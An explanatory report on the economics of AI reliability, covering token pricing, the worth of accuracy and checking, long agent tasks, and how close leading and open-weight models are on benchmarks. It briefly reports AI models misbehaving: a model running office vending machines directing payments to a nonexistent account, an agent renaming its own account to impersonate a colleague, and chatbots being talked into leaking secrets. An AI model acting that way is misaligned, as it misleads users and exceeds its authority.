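# Will buyers pay more for reliable AI as model capabilities converge?

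## What does the forecast claim, and what counts as reliable AI?

A handful of companies, usually called AI labs, train the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude and charge people to use them. In 2026 the best known were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which competed for customers with Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies. The most capable models on sale at a given time are called frontier models.

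According to a common forecast, roughly summarized, the leading AI models will end up about equally capable, and competition will then push the price of that capability down to little more than the cost of running it. Suppliers will have to compete on proven reliability instead, and buyers will pay extra for it. The forecast interests people who worry about AI safety as well as investors, because if it came true, AI labs would have a commercial reason to make their models safe.

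### How companies sell AI, and to whom

Businesses that connect their software to an AI model pay by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of a word. Sellers charge separate prices for text the model reads, text it writes, and text it has read recently and can reuse from a cache. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the July 2026 launch prices of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5: $5 per million tokens read, $25 per million written and $0.50 per million reused. At those rates, reading a 150,000-word file and writing a 7,500-word summary costs $1.25.

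Subscribers instead pay a flat fee for a certain amount of use, so a lab can raise the real price by reducing that use without changing the fee. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Anthropic did this in mid-2025, when it cut the number of requests subscribers could make.

Labs also sell through other companies. Amazon's cloud division offers Claude to its business customers through Bedrock, as Fortune (2026) describes, and Google also resells Anthropic's models, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. Many people never choose a model because they use a design tool or coding assistant whose maker chooses for them, sometimes picking a different model for each request. So a software firm often decides how much reliability to pay for, while its customers suffer from bad answers.

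Businesses matter most to this question because they pay by use and have the most to lose if AI is unreliable. Anthropic disclosed its finances in October 2026 in a Form S-1, the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's revenue for the first half of the year was $16.28 billion, about 80% of it from enterprises that pay by consumption. The research firm PitchBook (2026) put the number of customers with contracts above $1 million a year at more than 1,000. Many of these buyers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has responded by offering cheaper tokens to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years, but a large part of the market is still free to leave, so a supplier that wants to charge more has to keep showing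 these customers that its product is worth the price.

How far a supplier can raise its price also depends on who else can offer the same model. A closed model is available only from its developer or the developer's licensed partners, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, run the model and sell access to it. Patience (2026) reports in *Edition 15* that within three days in October 2026, Meta released a closed frontier model, Muse Wonder, and then the weights of Muse Spark Open, which runs on two desktop computers. Rival hosts can offer the same open-weight model, so they can undercut any price well above cost. Patience argues that open-weight models therefore limit what the closed labs can charge, even where few buyers switch to them.

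### Three kinds of reliability

"Reliable" can mean at least three things here, and a supplier can be good at one and poor at another.

Task reliability is how consistently a model does a job correctly, including when someone runs the same job twice or words it slightly differently. It overlaps with capability but is a separate property. Suppose two models both average 80% on a test of 100 tasks. The first solves the same 80 tasks every time, while the second has an 80% chance of solving each task on each run. Over five runs, the first model solves 80 tasks all five times, but the second does so for only about 33. A buyer can give the 20 tasks the first model fails to people, but can't do the same with the second because nobody knows in advance which tasks it will fail.

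Reliability is hard to separate from capability in practice. Kahn's 2025 profile of Anthropic describes how the company and the testing firm Andon Labs put an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in charge of the vending machines in Anthropic's office. The model told employees to pay into an account that did not exist, and it offered a 25% discount to all Anthropic staff, who were nearly all of its customers. It isn't clear from the anecdote whether the model was unable to run a shop or was able but erratic. This matters for the forecast because a buyer who pays more for a model that makes fewer mistakes may be paying for capability.

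Service reliability is whether a model is available, fast and stable when called. If a bank uses an AI model to answer customers and the model stops responding for an hour, those customers get no help, however good its answers usually are. Service reliability depends on the company running the computers as much as on the model. One company can have frequent outages while another hosting the same open-weight model has almost none.

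Behavioural safety is whether a model stays within its instructions and avoids serious harm to its user or to others. If a member of the public talks a company's chatbot into revealing company secrets, the company that bought the model bears the damage, so it has a strong reason to pay for a model that resists. If the same person extracts instructions for making a bioweapon, the harm would fall on people who neither bought nor sold the model, which economists call an externality. The buyer has weaker reasons to pay to prevent that kind of harm, namely fear of lawsuits, concern for its reputation, and conscience.

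Any supplier can claim all three. Reliability is verified when a buyer can confirm it before purchase, through tests, audits, a track record or an enforceable guarantee. Salesforce, which sells business software, told Kahn that its customers in finance and health care had pushed it towards Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure. Good marketing could have created that feeling, but Kahn adds that public safety tests by independent organisations supported their view. Such outside evidence distinguishes verified reliability from a supplier's claim. A guarantee goes further, since the supplier loses money if its claim is false.

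### The forecast as five claims

The forecast is easier to test as separate claims. In the table, a quality-adjusted price is the lowest price for a fixed level of measured capability.

| Claim | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Capabilities converge. | The gap between the best model and its nearest rivals shrinks over several releases, on buyers' own work as well as on public tests. | The gap holds or grows, or a leader opens a new gap each time rivals close the old one. |
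| 2. Quality-adjusted prices collapse towards cost. | The price of a fixed level of capability falls, and sellers' margins on it fall too. | Prices fall only because costs do, and margins hold or widen. |
| 3. Suppliers differ in reliability, and buyers can see it. | Outside tests find lasting differences between equally capable models, and buyers can check them before they sign. | Equally capable models prove equally reliable, rankings reshuffle with every release, or buyers have only the seller's word. |
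| 4. Buyers pay for the difference. | Of two equally capable models, the more reliable one sells at a higher price. | Buyers praise reliability in surveys and then choose the cheaper or the more capable model. |
| 5. The payment rewards the safety work that matters. | The extra money goes to labs that do more to prevent severe harm to outsiders, because they do more. | The extra money buys accuracy and uptime, and work on severe harms depends on law or on a lab's own convictions. |

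The second claim requires evidence of thin margins, which are the sign of a commodity, a product whose suppliers are interchangeable to buyers. Falling prices are not enough, because better chips and software lower the cost of running a model anyway. The fourth claim requires evidence of a reliability premium, the extra price a buyer pays for higher reliability when capability is the same. A high price for a model that is also the most capable on the market is weak evidence of that premium.

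Some of the claims could also hold without the others. Buyers might pay for reliability while capability gaps stay wide, so the fourth claim would hold without the first. Or models might become cheap and interchangeable, and AI companies might compete on something other than reliability.

### Who argues for which part

The people who argue most firmly that models are becoming commodities are mostly not the people who expect a market for reliability.

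Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made the best-known version of the commodity argument in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He suggested that a lab may do the hard work of inventing a better model, only to find that it is "one copy away" from becoming a commodity. He expected that there would always be a fairly capable open-weight model, which a company with its own data and good "scaffolding" (the software around a model that feeds it documents and tools) could train further and use for most of its work. But he added that "the argument can be made both ways", and conceded that a single model far ahead of all others would take the whole market. Microsoft sells cloud computing and office software and gains if models are cheap, so his view also reflects where he would like the profits to go.

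His other interviewer, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, disagreed. He said Anthropic's gross margin on running its models had risen from well below 40% to above 60% during 2025, even though there were more competitors and more Chinese open-weight models than ever. If that is right, the second claim did not hold that year.

By October 2026 some investors no longer hedged the claim that AI models were becoming interchangeable. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2026), for example, wrote in *A Change in AI Strategy* that models "have reached commodity status". His evidence included a price cut of more than 80% on one OpenAI model and a fall in frontier models' share of all tokens, from 53% in August to the mid-40s, as companies moved to smaller and cheaper ones. The fall in share is ambiguous, because buyers may choose a smaller model when they don't need the best one, even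 if they don't think the best ones are interchangeable. Tunguz advised the labs to win users by controlling the interface and reselling other companies' models, but his advice did not mention reliability.

The main advocates of the third and fourth claims are Anthropic's leaders, who are selling the product. Dario Amodei, the company's co-founder and chief executive, told Kahn in 2025 that "businesses value trust and reliability" and spoke of "synergies" between safety research and models that appeal to companies. Kate Jensen, who ran Anthropic's business in the Americas, said that many customers preferred Claude because they trusted it to do what they asked. Kahn was more cautious. He wrote that most enterprises would pay more for even a slight advantage in accuracy on essential tasks, but that this could change as the gap between models narrows. This is close to the reverse of the forecast,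 which holds that convergence makes reliability valuable. Which view is right depends largely on whether the gap is narrowing in reliability too or only in peak performance.

Amodei also offers a version of the fifth claim. He told Kahn that selling to businesses aligns a lab's safety incentives with its customers' better than chasing consumers' attention does. The idea of a "race to the top" extends this to rivals, who would have to match a safer competitor. Anthropic's own filing gives some reason to doubt the strong form of that view. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and hardly any single customer would pay to reduce a risk that everyone shares. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*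 (2026) says must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. One natural reading is that the founders did not expect customers' money to be enough. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that Anthropic commits in the filing to slowing the advance of frontier models only if the rest of the industry does the same.

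### Rival forecasts

Some observers think buyers will keep paying more for capability. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) argues that critics are right that any individual model soon becomes a commodity, but wrong about the labs, which profit by staying ahead with the next model. In June 2026 PitchBook scored the durability of Anthropic's competitive position at 9.0 out of 10, and cited a lead of 10.6 percentage points over OpenAI on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming ability. Then the lead weakened. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown largely to a period when its models were weaker relative to rivals', though he also mentions data-retention problems and a possible seasonal dip. If he is right, customers who supposedly valued Claude for its dependability moved some of their spending when others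 caught up on performance, which is when a reliability premium should have kept them. One quarter at one company is weak evidence, but more episodes like this would help show whether buyers pay extra for reliability.

A second rival forecast is that, because of distribution and switching costs, companies that already have the customers, their data and their daily habits will keep them, whichever model runs underneath. Nadella and Tunguz both lean this way. But business buyers have shown that they can easily change the model itself. Kahn reports that Microsoft had used only OpenAI's models in its office assistant, then switched to Claude for spreadsheets and presentations when it found that Claude did them better. The switching costs here protect Microsoft, which owns the office software, far more than they protect OpenAI or Anthropic.

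The bleakest forecast for the labs is that buyers will choose between models on price alone. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) reports that AI companies, after years of competing to have the best model, are starting to compete on cost. It appeared in a September week when new releases wiped out much of xAI's price advantage within 24 hours. By then, mid-tier models delivered 90% of the capability of flagship models at one-sixth of the cost, according to *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026). Buyers had been complaining about cost for months, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called corporate worry about it "the most fair criticism of AI so far" (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, Axios, 2026).

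This last forecast could come true even if reliability remains important, because every serious supplier might offer it and none might be able to charge extra for it. Jensen came close to saying this when she told Kahn that doing what the customer asked "shouldn't really be a massive enterprise differentiator", although in 2025 it still was.

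## How much is a more reliable model worth to a buyer?

A more reliable model's value to a buyer is distinct from the price a seller can charge for it, but both depend heavily on what the buyer would do without the model.

### The value of getting one task right

Suppose a company gives an AI model a small task, such as reading an invoice and entering the amount owed. The model gets it right with probability *p*. A correct result is worth *V* to the company, an error that nobody notices costs it *L*, and each attempt costs *c*. On average, the company gains

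*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *c*

per task. A better model makes a correct result more likely and an unnoticed error less likely by the same amount, so the company should pay up to (the rise in *p*) × (*V* + *L*) more for it.

If *V* is $10, *L* is $50 and *p* rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the better model is worth $2.40 more per task (0.04 × $60). That is twelve times the $0.20 the company pays per attempt to run the weaker model. Of the $2.40, $2.00 comes from avoiding errors and $0.40 from additional correct results.

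Extra accuracy often costs much less than this. *Artificial Effort* (2026) compares models on tasks like those people are paid to do in online experiments. The most accurate models averaged 82.5% for less than $0.25 a task, and a cheap one managed 78% for $0.03. By the formula, the extra 4.5 points are worth the extra 22 cents to anyone whose *V* and *L* total more than about $4.90. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) found an even lower threshold on hard mathematics questions. If speed didn't matter, "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were the better buy when a mistake cost more than one cent. In both comparisons the more accurate models were probably more capable too, so neither isolates the value of reliability.

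*L* is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. For medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson put the average malpractice payout at about $500,000, but their figures imply that only about one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit. That makes the expected cost of an error about $333, although they also give a rounder figure of $1,000. *L* leaves out most of the harm from a wrong diagnosis, because that harm falls on the patient.

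The formula also implies a minimum reliability: with these numbers, the company loses money on any model that is right less than about 84% of the time. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) bases its theory of demand on such thresholds, with each buyer paying nothing until a model reaches the quality that buyer needs. If the weaker of two models falls below the minimum, the buyer's alternative to the better model is to use a person or leave the task undone, so (the rise in *p*) × (*V* + *L*) overstates what the better model is worth.

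### Checking the results

Now suppose the company can check each result for $0.50 and rerun the task if the result is wrong. If the check catches every error and each new attempt has the same chance of success, a correct result takes 1/*p* attempts on average and costs (*c* + $0.50)/*p*. With *c* at $0.20, that is 73.7 cents for the 95% model and 70.7 cents for the 99% model. The company gets a correct result either way, so the better model is now worth only about three cents more per correct result.

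How much the better model is worth therefore depends on the cost of a check. The table assumes that the company uses each model in the most profitable way.

| Cost of one check | Best use of the 95% model | Best use of the 99% model | Extra worth of the 99% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | Check every result | Check every result | $0.03 |
| $1.00 | Check every result | Use unchecked | $0.46 |
| $2.00 | Check every result | Use unchecked | $1.52 |
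| $3.00 | Use unchecked | Use unchecked | $2.40 |

The company should check the 99% model's work only if a check costs less than about 59 cents, but it should check the 95% model's work at any price up to $2.84. Between those two prices, the better model is valuable mainly because the company doesn't have to check its work. The company therefore has a reason to pay more for reliability only when checks are expensive.

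*From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for security operations centres, where analysts investigate possible cyberattacks. It estimates how much a centre could afford to spend on introducing AI, as a share of its normal running costs, after accounting for the time analysts spend checking the AI's answers and redoing the wrong ones. For the most accurate models, and with little uncertainty about the inputs, letting the AI work without human checking raised that share from about 10% to between 80% and 90%. Eliminating the extra cost of rework raised it only to 20%, and the price of the model mattered little. But the simulations assumed that no errors went unnoticed, which probably makes unchecked AI look better than it is.

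Buyers can also check more or less thoroughly. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses the same formula for the value of a task, but assumes that each further improvement in checking takes more work than the last. A reviewer can spot the obvious errors quickly, but finding the rest may mean redoing the calculation or calling in an expert. The paper finds that people switch abruptly between doing the work themselves, checking the AI's work and accepting it unchecked. A small gain in reliability might therefore be worth a lot to a buyer who can now stop checking, but almost nothing to another buyer.

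The person who decides whether to check the AI's work is often an employee, who loses less than the employer if something goes wrong. In Huang and colleagues' worked example, the difference between success and failure is worth 26 units to the employer and 14 to the employee. A better AI can leave the employer worse off, because the employee stops checking too soon.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) notes that early AI products succeeded in chat and image generation, where people can easily judge the result. Longer and more complex work is harder to judge, and checking some of it costs more than it is worth. The paper predicts that companies will automate such work anyway and accept the hidden risks. If so, those companies have the strongest reason to pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes.

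### Why long tasks raise the stakes

Companies increasingly use AI agents, which are models that carry out jobs with many steps using software tools. Suppose a job has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the job correctly about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish it correctly about 95% of the time. A buyer who tried both models on single steps would hardly notice the difference.

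*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same reasoning to calculate how long a job a model can handle. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and the buyer wants the whole job to succeed with probability *s*, the job can have up to ln *s* / ln *p* steps. For an even chance of success, that is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. So a gain that looks tiny on a test of single steps can make the model useful for jobs ten times as long.

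Checking removes less of the premium here than it did for the invoice. Say the 50-step job costs $10 to run, and a person can check the finished work for $5. Each accepted job then costs $24.79 with the 99% model and $15.77 with the 99.9% model, because every failure wastes a whole run. The better model saves the company about $9 per job, even though a check costs only half as much as a run.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows how this affects the way companies organise work. When an AI carries out several steps in a row, one person can check the final result, so adding another automated step doesn't raise the cost of checking, but it does lower the chance that the whole chain succeeds. As models become more reliable, companies can use longer chains with fewer human checkpoints, but they reorganise only when reliability passes certain thresholds.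 An improvement may therefore change nothing, or it may let a company automate a whole block of work at once.

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) analyzes this kind of problem. Kremer named the theory after the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. A product requires *n* tasks, and its expected value is proportional to *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ, where each *q* is the average share of the product's value that survives that task. Kremer assumes that quantity can't replace quality, so a restaurant, for example, can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones.

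Because the *q*s multiply, reliability is worth most to companies that are already reliable in everything else. If the success rate of one step in a ten-step process rises from 95% to 99%, the success rate of the whole process rises by about 3.7 percentage points when the other nine steps each succeed 99% of the time, but by only about 1.5 when they each succeed 90% of the time. A well-run bank should therefore pay more for a dependable model than a company whose records are full of mistakes, other things being equal. Gans and Goldfarb apply the theory to AI in *O-Ring Automation* and add that workers who hand one task to a machine have more time for their other tasks. If they do those tasks better as a result, the machine's reliability becomes more valuable.

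### When errors are not independent

The figures of 61% and 95% assume that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at the next. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats this as a useful starting point but not an established law, and concludes that long jobs tend either to go fine or to go badly off course. An agent that went off course in 2% of its jobs, got half the steps wrong in those, and made no mistakes in the rest would be right on 99% of all steps, like the model above, but would complete 98% of its jobs instead of 61%. So a buyer can't infer how an agent will do on long jobs from its accuracy on single steps.

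How much a more reliable model is worth also depends on whether agents notice and repair their mistakes. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten would do as well as one that makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps and repairs none. So a buyer might reasonably pay as much for the ability to recover from mistakes as for a lower rate of mistakes.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original mistake typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the job failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The paper also describes an agent that needed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for information. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining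 81 turns waiting for a reply.

This study has two limits. Wang and colleagues looked only at failed runs, so they show that agents often miss evidence of their own errors when they fail, but not how often agents repair a mistake and go on to succeed. They also used an AI model, Claude, to read and label the runs.

Kremer also considers work done in stages, where someone can catch a defect before the next stage begins. In that case the best workers should go last, because a mistake near the end destroys more finished work. Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of the figure before he painted the face and hands. A company that checks an agent's work between stages could likewise use a cheap model early and pay for a better one at the end. Without those checks, an early mistake can ruin everything after it, so saving money on the early stages is riskier.

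### Why sellers can't charge the full value

In Kremer's theory, wages rise steeply with reliability because a highly reliable worker can take only one job at a time, so employers bid against each other. But an AI model can work for thousands of customers at once, as long as there are enough computers to run it. If two suppliers both offer a 99% model, they will undercut each other until the price is close to cost. The company with the invoices still gains $2.40 per task compared with using a 95% model, but it keeps that gain instead of paying it to the supplier.

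The supplier of the most reliable model can charge extra only for its lead over the next best. Suppose the best model is right 99% of the time, and the runner-up is right 98.5% of the time and sells for $0.20. The leader can charge this company at most $0.20 + 0.005 × $60, or $0.50. That 30-cent premium doesn't depend on how much worse the remaining models are.

Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, worked out the general version. Their buyers differ in how much they value quality, as AI buyers differ in *V* + *L*. If a seller offers two versions, the most a buyer will pay for the better one is the price of the worse one plus what the difference is worth to that buyer. A monopolist therefore has a reason to make the cheap version worse than it would be in a competitive market, so that demanding customers will pay more to avoid it. Competition pushes the price of each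 version down to its cost. A more reliable model could still sell for more because it costs more to run, but the higher price would bring no extra profit.

*The Economics of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) extends this theory to AI. In its model, buyers differ in how much they value accuracy and in how many tasks they have. A seller without competitors earns the most by offering a menu of plans, each with a fixed fee and a charge for use, and by taking a higher markup from heavier users. Different prices for different levels of quality are therefore consistent with market power, but we can't tell from those prices how much of that power would survive competition.

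Companies have a reason to differ in quality if competing as equals would destroy their profits. Shaked and Sutton (1982), in *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation*, study firms that first decide whether to enter a market, then choose their quality and finally set prices. With two firms, one chooses the highest possible quality and the other deliberately chooses a lower one, because a price war between firms of equal quality would leave both with no profit. Even the lower-quality firm earns more when the better one improves, because the two then compete less on price.

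With three or more firms, the result reverses. At least two choose the highest quality, its price falls to zero, and no firm makes any money. That would be bad news for AI labs hoping to charge a premium, since at least three compete at the frontier. But Shaked and Sutton assume that quality costs nothing to produce and has a fixed maximum, and that buyers can see it, which is often untrue of AI. Their limit of two profitable firms depends on buyers having fairly similar incomes. A wider range of incomes would allow more firms to make a profit, though Shaked and Sutton couldn't prove that the firms would then choose different qualities. AI buyers vary enormously in what an error costs them, so the market may support several levels of reliability at different prices.

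### Substitutes for a reliable model

A buyer can also make a weaker model more reliable, and the cost of doing so limits what anyone can charge for a better one. The buyer can check the weaker model's answers and retry when they're wrong, or run the model several times and take the majority answer. If the 95% model's errors are independent, the majority answer from three runs is right 99.3% of the time, which beats a single run of the 99% model. The two additional runs cost $0.40, and the extra worth of the 99% model falls from $2.40 to about $0.24. Taking the majority answer doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time.

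Buyers can also give the model narrower tasks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which a system broke a very long task into the smallest possible steps and corrected errors along the way. The researchers treated a badly formatted answer as a warning that the reasoning behind it might be wrong too. Without error correction, a model that was right on 99.9% of steps would have practically no chance of completing a million steps correctly. The result is strong evidence that good engineering can replace a better model on work that divides neatly into small steps, though much office work doesn't divide that way.

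Human review costs less if people see only the doubtful cases, but the model has to signal when it is unsure. Zellinger and Thomson tested a version of this with two models, in which a smaller one answered when it was confident and passed the rest to a larger one. The larger model alone was usually the better choice once a mistake cost as little as 10 cents. The exception was a pair that started with Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta that did comparatively poorly on its own, which beat the larger model alone even when a mistake cost up to $10,000. Zellinger and Thomson stress that the performance of such pairs depends on how well the smaller model's uncertainty can be measured, so a model that is often wrong may still be valuable if buyers can tell when not to trust it.

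These substitutes are of little use to some buyers:

- **Buyers whose agents do things they can't undo.** Ordinary software can label a payment request so that the bank ignores a repeat. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent writes the request afresh each time, so the label may not match. Returning the agent to an earlier state doesn't return the money, and the agent may even pay again.
- **Buyers who can't wait.** An online shop loses customers if its search is slow, so it can't run every query three times. When Zellinger and Thomson priced delay at $10 a minute, reasoning models paid off only if a mistake cost more than $10, compared with one cent when delay was free. So buyers in a hurry may have to do without slow, careful models too, and would pay most for one that is both fast and right.
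- **Buyers for whom checking is as hard as the work.** If only a senior lawyer can tell whether a legal opinion is sound, reviewing it may take nearly as long as writing it.
- **Buyers without the money or skill to check.** *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests offering cheap service for routine tasks and verified service for critical ones, but warns that safety could then become a luxury good. A small firm may need verified work as much as a bank does and still be unable to afford it.

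Some of these buyers can instead pass the risk back to the supplier by paying only for successful results. The rest have good reason to pay for a more reliable model until a rival offers one nearly as good for less.

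## Have the capabilities of leading models converged?

In late 2026 the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were about equally capable on broad measures. The best open-weight models were roughly four to ten months behind, depending on the test, but for many jobs this gap made no difference.

These comparisons have different consequences for price. If Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are equally capable, the two companies can undercut each other, but they are only two sellers. If an open-weight model is as capable as theirs, any company that hosts it can undercut both. If a cheap model already does everything a buyer needs, that buyer has little reason to pay more for the leading one.

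### How one number summarises many tests

Many estimates of these gaps use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which comes from the research group Epoch AI. A single benchmark, or standard test, stops being informative once every good model gets nearly full marks, and different models often take different tests. The index gets round this by estimating a capability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each benchmark at the same time. As Epoch's researchers explain in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), they assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

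1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. They then look for the values that best fit all the known scores. On the resulting scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, is at 150.

Suppose *a* is 0.2 and two models have capabilities of 150 and 158. They would score 31% and 69% on a benchmark of difficulty 154, but 98% and 99.6% on one of difficulty 130. An easy benchmark can therefore make models seem to have converged when they haven't.

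### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

In October 2026 the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored within three points of each other. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 169, and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. Google had risen quickly, as its Gemini 3.8 Flash had scored only 157 in early September. In November Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, and Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. The leaders are close together, but each new release can reopen a gap of several points for a few weeks.

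The overall score also hides differences between models in specific skills. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports an early comparison in which GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, though Epoch later revised both scores upwards as results came in. Astra set a record in mathematics, but Fable led in software engineering by 167 to 164. A bank that wants a model to write code and a laboratory that wants one for calculations might each clearly prefer a different model, even though the two are nearly level overall.

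Benchmark scores might also hide differences in how well models do paid work. The Remote Labor Index tests this by giving AI agents real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent scored 2.5% when the test first came out. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, against 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. In November, Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

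The freelance results suggest that a small gap on the ECI can matter a lot commercially. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 on the index and did about equally well on the freelance projects. Fable 5.2 scored five points higher and completed twice as many. The ECI's formula allows for a difference this large, since a five-point lead is enough to turn 21% into roughly 42% if *a* is about 0.2. The results are weaker evidence that models with equal scores differ, because Anthropic's figure is for GPT-6 Astra, and Fable 5.2's November tie on the ECI was with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

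Epoch's tests on its own staff's work support the same reading. Hong and Burnham gave six models one attempt at each of 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, with about as much context as a new employee would get. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% of the available marks. Neither could reliably do the work to the standard Epoch expects of its staff, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that their successors couldn't either. Eleven tasks is a small sample, but the results give no sign that either leader was far better than the other at real work.

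Google looks weaker on harder material. The research firm SemiAnalysis built a test called GDPx from 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 16.4% for Fable 5.2 and 10.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's best. The true gap may be larger, because safety filters stopped the OpenAI and Anthropic models from attempting some tasks. But SemiAnalysis deliberately chose fields where the most capable models should be most useful, so the gap is probably wider than it would be in ordinary office work.

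### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI has estimated several times how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, and others have measured the lag with different tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), examines hacking skills. In *how far behind are open models*, independent researchers combined 17 benchmarks and recorded how long open-weight models took to match each score after a closed model first reached it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds a test that involves photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

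| Date | What the estimate covers | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Overall ECI since January 2023 (Epoch AI) | About 3 months, or 7 points |
| May 2026 | Overall ECI since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 8 points |
| May 2026 | Nine public benchmarks (*how far behind are open models*) | 4–6 months |
| May 2026 | Eight private benchmarks (*how far behind are open models*) | 8–10 months |
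| July 2026 | Cyber capabilities (AISI) | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber capabilities (Mantell and Stewart) | 6–7 months |

The rise from three months to four is too small to count as a trend. Epoch's margin of error for the three-month figure ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months, and that average included a period in 2024 when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model. Epoch's method also favors open-weight models in both figures, because it counts a model as having caught up when the remaining difference could be noise. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the 2026 lag was six months instead of four.

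Open-weight models lagged nearly twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones, which suggests that public scores overstate how capable these models are. Anyone can train a model on problems that resemble a public test, but it's harder to do that when the questions are secret. Hosting problems may explain part of the difference, since researchers often run open-weight models through outside companies whose technical faults can lower the scores. The researchers still suspect that the lag is even longer in real work, because the big closed labs have more business customers and learn from how those customers use their models.

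In cyber capabilities, AISI found that the lag had shrunk from 6–10 months in 2025, and Epoch's later estimate was at the long end of AISI's new range. The two results are compatible because AISI measured the lag on the day each open-weight model came out, while Epoch measured it in October, when the best one, GLM-5.3, had been out for at least two months. AISI also warned that its result couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the big jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. Six months later, GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the cyber version of the index, still just short of both.

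The gap between the United States and China was nearly the same as the gap between closed and open-weight models, because Chinese companies made most of the best open-weight models. *How far behind are open models* found nearly the same results for the period since mid-2024 when it counted only Chinese open models. In Epoch's May data, the open-weight Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 152, higher than Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153 five months earlier.

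SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about open-weight models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that the gap widens and narrows in cycles. A closed lab pulls ahead with a breakthrough, then others work out how it was done. Open-weight models took eight and a half months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and under five months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which many experts regard as the start of the era of AI agents. By this measure, each cycle takes about half as long as the one before.

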